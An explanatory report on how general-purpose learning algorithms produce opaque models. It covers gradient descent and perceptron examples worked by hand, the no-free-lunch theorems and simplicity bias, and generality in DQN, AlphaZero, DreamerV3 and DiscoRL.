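# General-purpose learning algorithms and the opacity of the models they produce

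## How a learning algorithm turns data into a model

To make software with machine learning, people write a procedure for adjusting numbers, called a learning algorithm, and a computer runs it on examples until the numbers give useful results. This produces a learned model, which is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a question, and returns an output, such as a label or an answer. Depending on the data, much the same learning algorithm can produce a model that plays Go, one that translates French or one that detects skin cancer. Engineers can explain the learning algorithm line by line, but they can seldom explain the model's outputs in the same way. Researchers call this lack of explanation opacity.

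The problem has grown as models have come to perform a wider range of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that perform a variety of tasks, such as producing text and images or operating a computer. It lists the poor understanding of their inner workings as one of the technical obstacles to managing their risks.

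### Written rules and fitted numbers

For most of the history of computing, programmers had to spell out the steps a machine would follow. Fleuret's *Principles and Applications of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a program that breaks 15,345 into its prime factors. The program tries divisors from 2 upwards, prints the first that divides the number evenly, divides by it and repeats with the result. The output is 3, 3, 5, 11, 31. The programmer wrote each line knowing what it had to do, and could find the faulty line if the output were wrong.

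Fleuret then gives the example of predicting a person's blood pressure from their age. The programmer decides only that the prediction will follow a straight line, a slope times the age plus a constant. A fitting procedure sets the slope and the constant by adjusting them until the line runs close to the recorded patients' data.

Large AI models extend the blood pressure line to a much larger scale. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts them with a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to. He borrows his colleague Chris Olah's phrase that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also spoke of growing a model in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The word fits the final numbers but fits the rest of the process badly, because people choose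 the form of the network, the data, the measure of success and the rule for changing the numbers, and can write all of these down exactly.

### The parts of a training run

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four components: an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule.

The architecture is the fixed pattern of calculations. In a neural network, it consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function to the next layer. (The term "weights" often includes the biases.) The architecture alone does not determine which function the network computes. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes it as a set of possible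 functions, one for each setting of the weights, from which training selects one. Most leading general-purpose models use the transformer architecture, in which a mechanism called attention controls how much each part of the input, such as each word of a sentence, affects the processing of the other parts.

The training data are a set of examples, and in supervised learning each example pairs an input with the correct output, its label. The objective, or loss function, turns the model's errors on those examples into a single number, which is lower when the outputs are better. A common choice is the squared difference between the model's output and the label.

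The learning rule changes the weights so as to bring the loss down. Nearly all of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses networks of many layers, relies on some version of gradient descent:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, and L for the loss. The gradient, ∇L, holds one number per weight, which measures how quickly the loss changes as that weight increases. The minus sign means each weight moves in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

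Suppose a model has a single weight w and outputs w times its input. It is trained on one example with input 2 and label 6, so the ideal weight is 3. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the squared loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. With η at 0.05, the first step moves w to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76; the second moves w to 2.28 and the loss drops to about 2.07. With η at 0.3, the first step moves w past 3 to 5.8, the loss rises to 31.36, and every later step overshoots by more. The formula is the same in both cases, so whether it reduces the loss here depends on η, which a person chose.

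Settings of this kind are called hyperparameters. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) describes them as anything that can be tuned, but not by the training algorithm itself. They include the learning rate and the number of examples to use at each step, and Stein and Raidl also count the architecture. Computing the loss over a very large dataset at every step would take too much memory, so developers estimate the gradient from a small random sample of examples each time. This variant is called stochastic gradient descent.

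A network's starting weights are also usually random, because units that started identical would receive identical updates and stay identical. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed normally end with different weights.

A model could reach a low loss on its training data by storing the answers, so developers hold back separate examples, the test data, and measure the finished model on those. A good score on the test data may indicate that the model generalises, meaning that it does well on inputs outside its training data. If developers also want to compare hyperparameters, they need a third separate set, the validation data. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) reserves the test set for the network that does best in that comparison.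 If the test set had also been used to choose the network, the test score would overstate how well the network generalises.

### A perceptron worked by hand

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957, is in its textbook form a network of one unit, small enough to train with pencil and paper. Give it two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. It has two weights and a bias, and it outputs 1 when the weighted sum w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b exceeds 0, and otherwise 0. The learning rule below is the one that Keller (2025), in *The Perceptron*, teaches, with the learning rate at 1 and a bias in place of his threshold:

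```
w1 = w2 = b = 0
repeat until a whole pass changes nothing:
    for each example (x1, x2, label):
        output = 1 if w1*x1 + w2*x2 + b > 0, else 0
        error  = label - output
        w1 = w1 + error*x1
        w2 = w2 + error*x2
        b  = b  + error
```

When the output is right, the error is 0 and the weights don't change. The algorithm raises the weights of the active inputs when the output is too low and lowers them when it is too high. An input of 0 adds nothing to the sum, so its weight stays the same.

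Suppose the examples always come in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, with the labels of the logical function OR: 0 for 00, and 1 for the other three. The sum for 00 is 0, the output is 0, and that is correct. The sum for 01 is also 0, but now the label is 1, so w2 and b each rise by 1. The run needs four corrections in all:

| Pass | Input | Sum | Output | Label | w1, w2, b after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
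| 1 | 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

The fourth pass brings no mistakes, and training stops at weights (1, 1) and bias 0.

Changing the labels of 01 and 10 from 1 to 0 makes the examples describe AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The first three outputs are correct only because the weights and bias are still zero. Then 11 gives 0 where the label is 1, so both weights and the bias rise to 1. On the next pass, 00 gives 1, which returns the bias to 0, and 01 gives 1, which lowers w2 to 0 and the bias to −1. The run makes ten corrections over five passes and stops after a sixth pass without mistakes, with weights (2, 1) and bias −2. The code is the same in both runs, but the two changed labels produce a model that computes a different function.

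Both results are still easy to read as rules. With (1, 1) and 0, either input alone raises the sum above zero. With (2, 1) and −2, both inputs are needed to do so, because the sum is 0 with the first alone, −1 with the second alone, and 1 with both.

Even this model has a feature that nobody intended. Its first weight is twice its second, although AND treats its two inputs alike. The order of the training examples caused this. If 10 is presented before 01, the run ends with weights of (1, 2) and a bias of −2 instead. The two models agree on all four training examples, but they can differ on inputs that neither run included. For the input (1, 0.5), the (2, 1) model outputs 1 and the (1, 2) model outputs 0.

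The architecture limits what any data can produce. If the examples are labeled for XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, the same code runs forever because no weights and bias fit all four examples. The label of 00 requires b to be at most 0. The labels of 01 and 10 require w2 + b and w1 + b to be above 0, so their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b, is also above 0. Since b is at most 0, w1 + w2 + b is at least as large as that sum, so the output for 11 must be 1, but its label is 0. Geometrically, a perceptron separates its inputs with a straight line, and no straight line puts 01 and 10 on one side and 00 and 11 on the other.

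If suitable weights exist, the procedure is certain to find some. Novikoff (1963) gave a short proof in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, which treats the weights as one arrow and a satisfactory setting as another. Every correction moves the weights at least some minimum distance in the direction of the satisfactory arrow, so after n corrections the square of their length must have grown at least in proportion to n². But a correction happens only after a mistake, when the weights point the wrong way for that example, so the squared length can grow by at most a fixed multiple of n. Since n² eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n, the corrections must stop.

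The perceptron rule is closely related to the gradient formula. *Analyzing the benefits of communication channels between deep learning models* (2019) derives the rule from a loss that is zero when the prediction is right and otherwise depends on the size of the weighted sum. Novikoff's guarantee does not extend to networks with many layers. Their loss has many local minima, and gradient descent may settle in one that is not the lowest. In practice it still usually finds good weights, for reasons that relate more to why general learners succeed at all.

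### From three numbers to billions

Rosenblatt expected that what a perceptron retained would be hard to read from the machine. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes two views of memory. In the first, the brain stores coded images, and anyone who knew the code could reconstruct what it remembered. Rosenblatt took the second view, that information is stored in the connections as a preference for one response over another, with no code that would let an observer recover the original.

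The two-input perceptron is so small that this hardly matters. Fleuret's slides include a network for recognising handwritten digits that takes fewer than twenty lines of code to define and train. It trains in under ten seconds and gets about 1% of digits wrong, yet it has 105,506 adjustable numbers. Large language models, which power chatbots, have billions or even trillions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025). Reading a billion numbers at one per second would take almost 32 years.

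Interpreting the weights is harder than finding the time to read them. In the perceptron, each weight applies to a named input, and anyone can check the rule against all four possible combinations of inputs. In a deep network, most weights connect one unnamed unit to another, and each weight's effect depends on thousands of others. Checking every possible input is also infeasible. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, the digit network's 28-by-28 grids would allow 2^784 different images, a number with 237 digits.

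Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every weight, internal value and gradient during training, and they conclude that the obstacle to understanding models is complexity rather than opacity. Stein and Raidl agree that researchers have this access and that the models are complex, but they call the result opacity. The disagreement is largely over the word "opacity", which has several distinct meanings.

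### Three things called "the algorithm"

"Algorithm" is a looser word still. People use it for three different things, and the perceptron has all of them.

The training code is the loop printed above. It runs while the weights are changing, and developers don't need it afterwards. Separate code runs the finished model. For the perceptron, this is one line that multiplies, adds and compares with zero, and it is the same for the OR model and the AND model. Whatever procedure the weights have come to carry out, such as "answer 1 if either input is on", came from the labels and is not written in any line of either program.

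The separation between code and learned weights is clearer in larger models. Fleuret shows two lines of code that load AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 60 million trained parameters, and apply it to a photograph of a dog. The highest score goes to "Weimaraner" and the next highest to "Chesapeake Bay retriever". The information that distinguishes the breeds is in the weights. Neither those two lines nor the training code contains it, and the same training code would work equally well for types of cloud.

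"We know exactly how the algorithm works" and "nobody knows how the algorithm works" can both be true of the same system, because the first refers to the code and the second to the learned procedure. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) refers to the learned procedure when it describes language models as learning their own strategies, which are inscrutable to their developers. A company that published all its code for training and running a model would still disclose very little about that procedure. The procedure for OR has a name and can be described in a sentence, but it is an open question how much of what a large network does can be described much more briefly than by listing its weights.

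### The stages of training a large model

Developers of large models usually train in stages, each of which changes the weights that the last one left.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. A language model is trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast collection of text. The labels come from the text itself, so nobody has to write them. The result is a base model, which developers then adapt to particular uses.

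Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a few thousand good answers to customers' questions or a hospital's labelled scans. The learning rule can stay the same, but training starts from the pretrained weights instead of random ones.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with a score, called a reward, instead of correct answers. The model takes a series of actions, such as moves in a game or steps in a proof, and receives a reward based on the final result. The algorithm then updates the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Pomona College's teaching notes, *Intro to Machine Learning and Perceptron* (2026), define the task as working out which action to take at each point when the reward comes only after the whole sequence. Developers of language models use reinforcement learning after pretraining, and the *International AI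 Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to work at this stage and to extra computation while the model is in use.

Prompting changes a model's output without changing any of its weights, so it is not a form of training. A user adds instructions or worked examples to the model's input, and they affect the output only while they remain there.

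## How one learning algorithm can suit many tasks

A learning algorithm is general to the extent that it produces good models for many different tasks when people change only the data. The perceptron code above is only slightly general, since it learned both OR and AND. A claim of generality depends on how varied the tasks are, how good the models have to be, and what people adjusted besides the data. If an engineer retunes the learning rate for every new task, the engineer's choices account for part of the success.

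A general learning algorithm can still produce narrow models. The perceptron code, for example, starts from zero each time and produces a model for one task only, whereas a chatbot performs many tasks with one set of weights. (Developers can also begin a new task with the weights from an old one.) It is not obvious why one procedure, starting afresh each time, should suit tasks with little in common. The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results, seem to rule this out.

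### Why every algorithm averages 50%

David Wolpert published an influential "no free lunch" theorem in 1996. In a binary classification problem, each input has one of two labels. According to the theorem, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, every learning algorithm has an average accuracy of 50% on unseen inputs across all such problems. This average includes every possible way of labelling the inputs, with equal weight on each.

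The two-input perceptron is small enough to check this by listing every case. There are four possible inputs, so there are 2^4 = 16 ways to label them. Suppose the perceptron trains on 00 and 01 only, and the test inputs are 10 and 11. The first input is 0 in both training examples, so its weight never moves from 0. The finished model therefore gives 10 the same label as 00, and 11 the same label as 01. The table shows its accuracy on the two unseen inputs for all 16 labellings:

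| Training labels of 00, 01 | Predictions for 10, 11 | If the truth is 0, 0 | If 0, 1 | If 1, 0 | If 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Every row averages 50%. OR and AND both score 50%, XOR scores 0%, and the rule "copy the second input" scores 100%.

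An algorithm that gives the opposite of the perceptron's answer on every unseen input also averages 50%. With training labels 0, 1 it scores 50%, 0%, 100% and 50%. Every algorithm has the same average because, whatever the training labels are, half of the labellings that fit them give an unseen input the label 0 and half give it 1, so either prediction is right half the time. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through a larger case, predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell. There are eight kinds of bowl and 256 labellings. Once the labels of six kinds are known, four labellings remain possible, and any prediction about the last two kinds scores 100% on one of them, 50% on two and 0% on one.

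The No Free Lunch theorem also applies to procedures that look absurd. Engineers often choose between learning algorithms by cross-validation, which means holding back part of the training data and keeping the algorithm whose models do best on it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines a scientist who keeps the algorithm that did worst. Averaged over all labellings, this scientist's models are just as accurate on unseen inputs as those chosen by cross-validation.

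### From the theorem to "each task needs its own learner"

People often cite these theorems as a reason to design a special learner for each problem. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Across all possible labellings, every learning algorithm averages 50% on unseen inputs.
2. So an algorithm that beats 50% on some labellings must fall below 50% on others.
3. The tasks that people want to solve are spread over the possible labellings much as a random draw would be.
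4. So an algorithm that does well on one of these tasks will do no better than chance across the rest, and each task needs its own.

The mathematics is sound, but real tasks do not resemble a random draw. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of a sequence of one million 1s. If every continuation were equally likely, the next element would be as likely to be 0 as 1, which nobody would believe of a real sequence. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an earlier analysis that describes a world of equally likely labellings as one "in which learning is impossible". Wolpert uses the equal weights as a tool for comparing algorithms and does not claim that they describe the real world.

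Another problem with the argument is that specialized learners would also fail if real tasks resembled a random draw. Having an expert look at the training data and pick a suitable learner would not help, because the expert and the learner together are a procedure that turns data into a model, so the theorem applies to them too.

Rejecting the premise does not yet show that any particular algorithm is general. Wolpert stresses that it is not enough to say that real tasks are unevenly spread, because they might be spread in a way that suits some other algorithm. What counts is the fit between the two. In simplified form, an algorithm's expected accuracy is

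Σ P(f) × (accuracy of the algorithm on f),

where the sum runs over all labellings f, and P(f) is the probability of meeting f. The table above gives two extreme cases. If the first input never affected the label, only the four labellings on the diagonal could occur. The perceptron would score 100% and its opposite 0%. If a change in the first input always reversed the label, the scores would be the other way round. Neither world has equal weights, and only one of them suits the perceptron.

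Wolpert then averages over all possible choices of P(f) and again finds that every algorithm is equal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only repeats the assumption at a higher level, since he now gives equal weight to every choice of P(f) with no better reason than before. They think the theorem worth keeping is a weaker one that needs no weights: for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some task on which it does badly and another algorithm does well. No such algorithm is universal, and each must have an inductive bias, a preference for some labellings over others that fit the training data equally well. An algorithm can still suit a wide range of real tasks if its bias matches something those tasks have in common.

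### A shared preference for simplicity

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real tasks share a low complexity, and that neural networks are biased towards low complexity too. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs a given string of data. A string of a million 1s has very low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, since there are far fewer short programs than long strings. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of n-bit strings have a program at least k bits shorter than n. For k = 21, that is less than one in a million.

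Real data are very different from datasets drawn uniformly at random. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes with the standard program bzip2. After they shuffled the data at random, the compressed file was 836.7 megabytes, so the savings depended on the order of the text. They put the probability of getting such a small file below 10^(−1,292,913,987) if all datasets were equally likely.

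In supervised learning, the labels matter more than the inputs. Goldblum and colleagues show that a trained model can serve as a way to compress labels, with the following bound:

K(Y|X)/n ≤ CE/ln 2 + (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c)/n

X stands for the inputs, Y for their labels and n for the number of examples. K(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that turns the inputs into the labels, so the left side is the number of bits per label. CE is the model's cross-entropy, a loss that is low when the model gives the correct labels a high probability. Dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits. K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the model itself, and c is a small constant.

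One way to read the bound is to imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender sends the model and then a code that corrects its predictions. Without a model, 100,000 labels from two equally common classes take 100,000 bits. If a model always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the corrections take about 0.152 bits per label, or 15,200 bits in all. If the model fits into 20,000 bits, the total is about 35,200, roughly a third of the original. Random labels would almost never compress that far.

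Goldblum and colleagues tried this on real datasets. They first balanced the classes in several tables so that a model could not save bits just by guessing the most common label. Small networks still compressed the labels of most of these tables to well under the number of bits needed to send them directly. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, did the same for two standard collections of small photographs. The bound also gives a new no-free-lunch theorem. Random labels almost certainly have no short description, so on a large enough dataset no model of limited size can predict them much better than chance.

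The most direct test of generality applied image networks to data that contained no images. A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights at every position in a picture. This suits photographs, because neighbouring pixels are related and an object can appear anywhere. Goldblum and colleagues gave such networks tables instead, for tasks such as predicting airline delays. They turned each row of a table into a picture by using one pixel for each feature and filling the remaining pixels with zeros, so two pixels being neighbours no longer meant that they were related.

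The networks nevertheless did well on unseen rows. To find out why, Goldblum and colleagues computed a limit on a model's error rate:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

R(h) is the expected error rate of the model h on new data, R̂(h) is its error rate on the training data, and K(h) is the length of its shortest program, written in a format that marks its own end. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ. With 100,000 examples, a model that fits into 5,000 bits will, with 99% probability, have an error rate on new data at most about 13 percentage points higher than on the training data. The formula has no term specific to images. For the tables, the limits came close to the networks' actual error rates, so low complexity is enough to explain most of their success. The test does not show whether a method designed for tables would do better.

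Part of the bias toward simplicity exists before training. Goldblum and colleagues had GPT-2 language models with random weights generate short sequences, and simple repeating patterns came out far more often than they would by chance. These models were untrained, so their bias must come from the architecture and how the starting weights were chosen. Trained GPT-2 models showed an even stronger preference for simple sequences. The researchers also tested GPT-3 on number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula became longer.

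Goldblum and colleagues also think that much of the remaining work of choosing a learner can be automated. Suppose a program compares 100 million models on 20,000 validation examples and keeps the best. Even though luck may have helped that model come first, there is a more than 99% probability that its error rate on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its validation result. In another experiment, they combined a small image network, which does well on small datasets, with a large one that does well on large datasets. A penalty favoured the small network unless the large one fitted the data better. The combination did well on both small and large datasets, without anyone having to choose between the networks by hand.

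Wolpert replies that such arguments assume from the start that tasks with short descriptions are more likely, which is a choice of P(f), and that the theorem allows some algorithms to be better than others under a suitable P(f). He is right about the mathematics. But Goldblum and colleagues also measured how compressible real datasets are, which is evidence about the P(f) people face. That evidence is limited because researchers chose which datasets to collect, and people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern.

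Low complexity is also not enough on its own, because the architecture must be able to represent the simple rule and training must find it. XOR has a very short description, but the perceptron cannot represent it. Goldblum and colleagues point to a similar limit in transformers, which do a bounded amount of computation on each input and so cannot carry out many short algorithms. On some problems with a recursive structure, transformers learn shortcuts that fail on new cases.

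### The bias as a second input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to how the argument describes a learning algorithm. In the no-free-lunch theorems, a learning algorithm takes only data as input, but many standard algorithms also need a set of candidate functions to choose from, called a hypothesis class. (Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this set a "model", but in this report "model" means the function that training produces.) The person applying the algorithm chooses a hypothesis class for the task, and that choice provides the inductive bias.

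The perceptron's candidates, for example, are the straight-line rules when its inputs are x1 and x2, and none of these computes XOR. If a person adds a third input, the product x1·x2, the candidates include rules that do compute it, such as the one with weights 1, 1 and −2 and a bias of 0. Novikoff's proof guarantees that the same update rule will then find a solution.

For algorithms like this, the sensible demand is that they do as well as possible with whatever hypothesis class they receive. One of Sterkenburg and Grünwald's examples is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. On average, the error rate of this candidate exceeds that of the best one in the class by at most

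√(ln|F| / 2n),

where |F| is the number of candidates and n the number of training examples. With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, the difference is at most about 2.6 percentage points. This holds for any true labelling, as long as the examples are independent draws from the same source. An algorithm that picks the candidate with the most errors will, by the same mathematics, approach the worst candidate in the class. So there is a clear sense in which one algorithm is better than the other, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the same case for cross-validation over its reverse.

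This guarantee is compatible with the 50% theorem because it is only relative to the hypothesis class. If the labels are random and there are far more possible inputs than training examples, every candidate in a class of moderate size has an error rate near 50%, so coming close to the best one doesn't help. Wolpert makes the more technical objection that such guarantees usually count errors over all inputs, including those in the training data, and he denies that they carry over to unseen inputs without an assumption about P(f). Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that in practice the error rate over all inputs is often almost the same as the error rate over unseen inputs.

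On this account, each task may need its own hypothesis class but not its own learning algorithm. The account doesn't justify any particular choice of class, which still depends on what the person knows about the task. It also fits deep learning less well than older methods, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge. A large network can represent so many functions that the hypothesis class excludes very little, and much of the bias lies in the architecture, the starting weights and the update rule. Explaining why deep networks suit many tasks therefore relies more on a built-in preference of the kind that Goldblum and colleagues describe. Looking at what people changed between tasks can show how much they still contributed in each case.

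### One set of settings for several games

Reinforcement learning is a hard test of whether one algorithm can suit many tasks. Rewards can be frequent or rare, large or small, and an algorithm that works for video games often needs a lot of expert tuning before it works for robots.

The system now known as DQN was an early success. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) reports its results on seven Atari video games, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, using the same architecture, learning algorithm and hyperparameters for all of them. Scores in these games differ enormously in size, so the researchers clipped the rewards during training, counting every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. This made it easier to use one learning rate throughout, but it also removed the difference between large and small rewards. One setting differed between games. The system normally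 chose a new action on every fourth frame, but the lasers in Space Invaders blink at a rate that made them invisible on those frames, so the researchers changed the setting for that game.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the procedure. For each position, a network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, with 800 simulations per move during training, and returns an improved set of move probabilities. When the game is over, gradient descent reduces the loss

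l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term of the loss function measures the difference between the game's actual result z and the network's estimate v. The second, summed over the moves, moves the network's probabilities p closer to the search's probabilities π. The last penalizes large weights θ. The improved network then guides the search in later games.

The loss, the search, the learning-rate schedule and nearly all other settings were the same for the three games. The table shows some of what differed, with AlphaZero's results in matches of 100 games against leading programs:

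| Game | Grids of numbers in the input | Moves the output can encode | Exploration noise (α) | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 119 | 4,672 | 0.3 | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 362 | 11,259 | 0.15 | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 17 | 362 | 0.03 | AlphaGo Zero | 60, 0, 40 |

The exploration noise makes the program try moves it would otherwise neglect, and Silver and colleagues set it according to the typical number of legal moves. They also gave AlphaZero the complete rules of each game, matched the network's layout to the board, and set a maximum length for games. The earlier AlphaGo Zero had exploited the fact that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected, but they removed this aid because chess and shogi lack the symmetry. The exact encoding of moves seems to have mattered little, since a plainer format for chess and shogi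 made training slightly slower but led to almost the same final result.

AlphaZero can learn various board games with known rules after people do a modest amount of preparation, but each model it produces is specific to one game. Silver and colleagues trained a separate model for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Match results also do not show that a model has no weaknesses, since researchers later found hidden flaws in strong Go programs.

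### DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested the algorithm DreamerV3 on a much wider range of tasks in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). DreamerV3 had no built-in rules of any game. It trains three networks together: a world model that predicts what will follow from possible actions, a critic that estimates how much reward will follow, and an actor that chooses the actions. The actor and critic learn mostly from sequences that the world model generates, so they need less experience of the real task.

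Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, among them Atari games, simulated robots, three-dimensional mazes and Minecraft. They kept the learning rate, the loss weights and the other listed hyperparameters the same throughout. To make this possible, they had to deal with the differences in scale that DQN's designers had handled by clipping. One of their tools is the function

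symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1),

which shrinks large numbers much more than small ones. It turns 1 into about 0.69 and 1,000 into about 6.9. The difference between a small and a large value survives, whereas clipping would turn both into 1. DreamerV3 applies symlog to numerical inputs, and it predicts rewards on a scale whose steps grow exponentially. It also rescales returns, the total rewards it expects, by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles. When Hafner and colleagues removed these and similar techniques one at a time, average performance fell, although each one mattered only for some tasks.

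Some settings still varied between benchmarks under the "single configuration". DreamerV3 trained on 32 to 1,024 time steps for each step of experience, depending on how much experience the benchmark allowed. The models had 200 million parameters in most domains and 12 million in the two robot-control domains. The number of frames for which each action was repeated also differed. Hafner and colleagues describe the amount of training and the model size as choices about how much computation to use, and DreamerV3 learned reliably over a range of values for both. But the same experiments show that larger models and more training per step improve the results.

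With these settings, DreamerV3 did better in every domain than PPO, a widely used general algorithm that also had fixed settings. It also beat many algorithms that experts had tuned for a single domain. It beat the specialised algorithm MuZero on Atari overall, but in Breakout it scored 384 against MuZero's 799. In ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, it only matched the best specialised method.

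DreamerV3's Minecraft result drew the most attention. The task is to find a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and requires a long chain of intermediate steps, such as making an iron pickaxe. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to do this without human demonstrations or a planned series of easier tasks. All ten runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, although by the end only 0.4% of episodes produced one. Hafner and colleagues kept the algorithm's default hyperparameters but changed the environment. Their version holds the jump key down long enough for a jump to happen, makes blocks easier to break, and no longer ends an episode as soon as the diamond ore breaks, which had often happened before the player could collect the diamond. It also gives a reward for each of 12 milestones. These changes are reasonable, but someone had to play the game to learn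 which were necessary.

### DiscoRL and the learned update rule

People wrote the update rules of DQN, AlphaZero and DreamerV3. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, Nature, 2025) automates part of this work by learning an update rule through training. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had already described a rule learned in toy environments that also worked to some extent on Atari games. DiscoRL learned its rule from much more complex environments.

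DiscoRL has two levels. At the lower level are many agents, each a network that plays in its own environment. An agent outputs the probabilities of its actions and an estimate of their value, as in many earlier systems. It also outputs two lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. At the upper level is one more network, the meta-network, which all the agents share. It reads a short stretch of an agent's experience, including the agent's outputs and rewards and whether the episode ended. It then produces targets for the action probabilities and for the two lists, and the agent's weights change so as to bring its outputs closer to these targets. In simplified form, an agent with weights θ reduces the loss

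L(θ) = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux,

where π stands for the action probabilities, y and z for the lists without assigned meaning, and the hats mark the meta-network's targets. D measures the distance between a target and an output, and L_aux contains some additional targets that people designed.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. To improve it, the researchers estimate how a change in its weights η would affect the agents' performance J:

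∇_η J ≈ E[(∇_η θ)(∇_θ J)]

The gradient used to train the meta-network has two factors. The first is how the meta-network's weights affect the agent's weights after a series of updates, and the second is how the agent's weights affect its performance. Following this gradient gradually leads the meta-network to produce targets from which agents learn faster. The trained meta-network can then be used to train new agents in other environments.

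Oh and colleagues first learned a rule called Disco57 from 57 Atari games. It scored 13.86 on those games, higher than any published rule that people had designed, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the paper. The figure is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results. Researchers usually rescale Atari scores first, so that random play counts as 0 and a human player's result as 1.

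The meta-network had learned from the Atari games, so results on other games are better evidence of generality. Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen and was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. On NetHack, a very complex dungeon game, it reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition without game-specific rewards or subtasks. A second rule, Disco103, was learned from ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional tasks as well as Atari. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to the best result on Sokoban, a puzzle game, though neither game was used to discover it. In all these tests, the rule for learning carried over, but new agents still had to learn each game from scratch.

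This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. The environments used for discovery gave the rule its bias, and a more varied set gave it a bias that suited more tasks. The strongest results all come from games or game-like environments with a fixed list of possible actions, so it is less clear how well the rule would handle, say, a robot's continuous movements. People still designed the agents' architecture, the general form of the loss and the procedure for training the meta-network, and they chose the environments. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 processor cores. Other ways of learning an algorithm might work better or need less computation, but *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers had done little to compare them.

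DiscoRL also complicates the contrast between an algorithm that engineers can explain and a model that they cannot. The perceptron's update rule takes three lines, and a reader can see why a mistake on an active input changes that input's weight. In DiscoRL, the update rule is in the weights of the meta-network. The code that trained the meta-network is still readable, but reading it doesn't reveal why a particular experience leads to a particular target.

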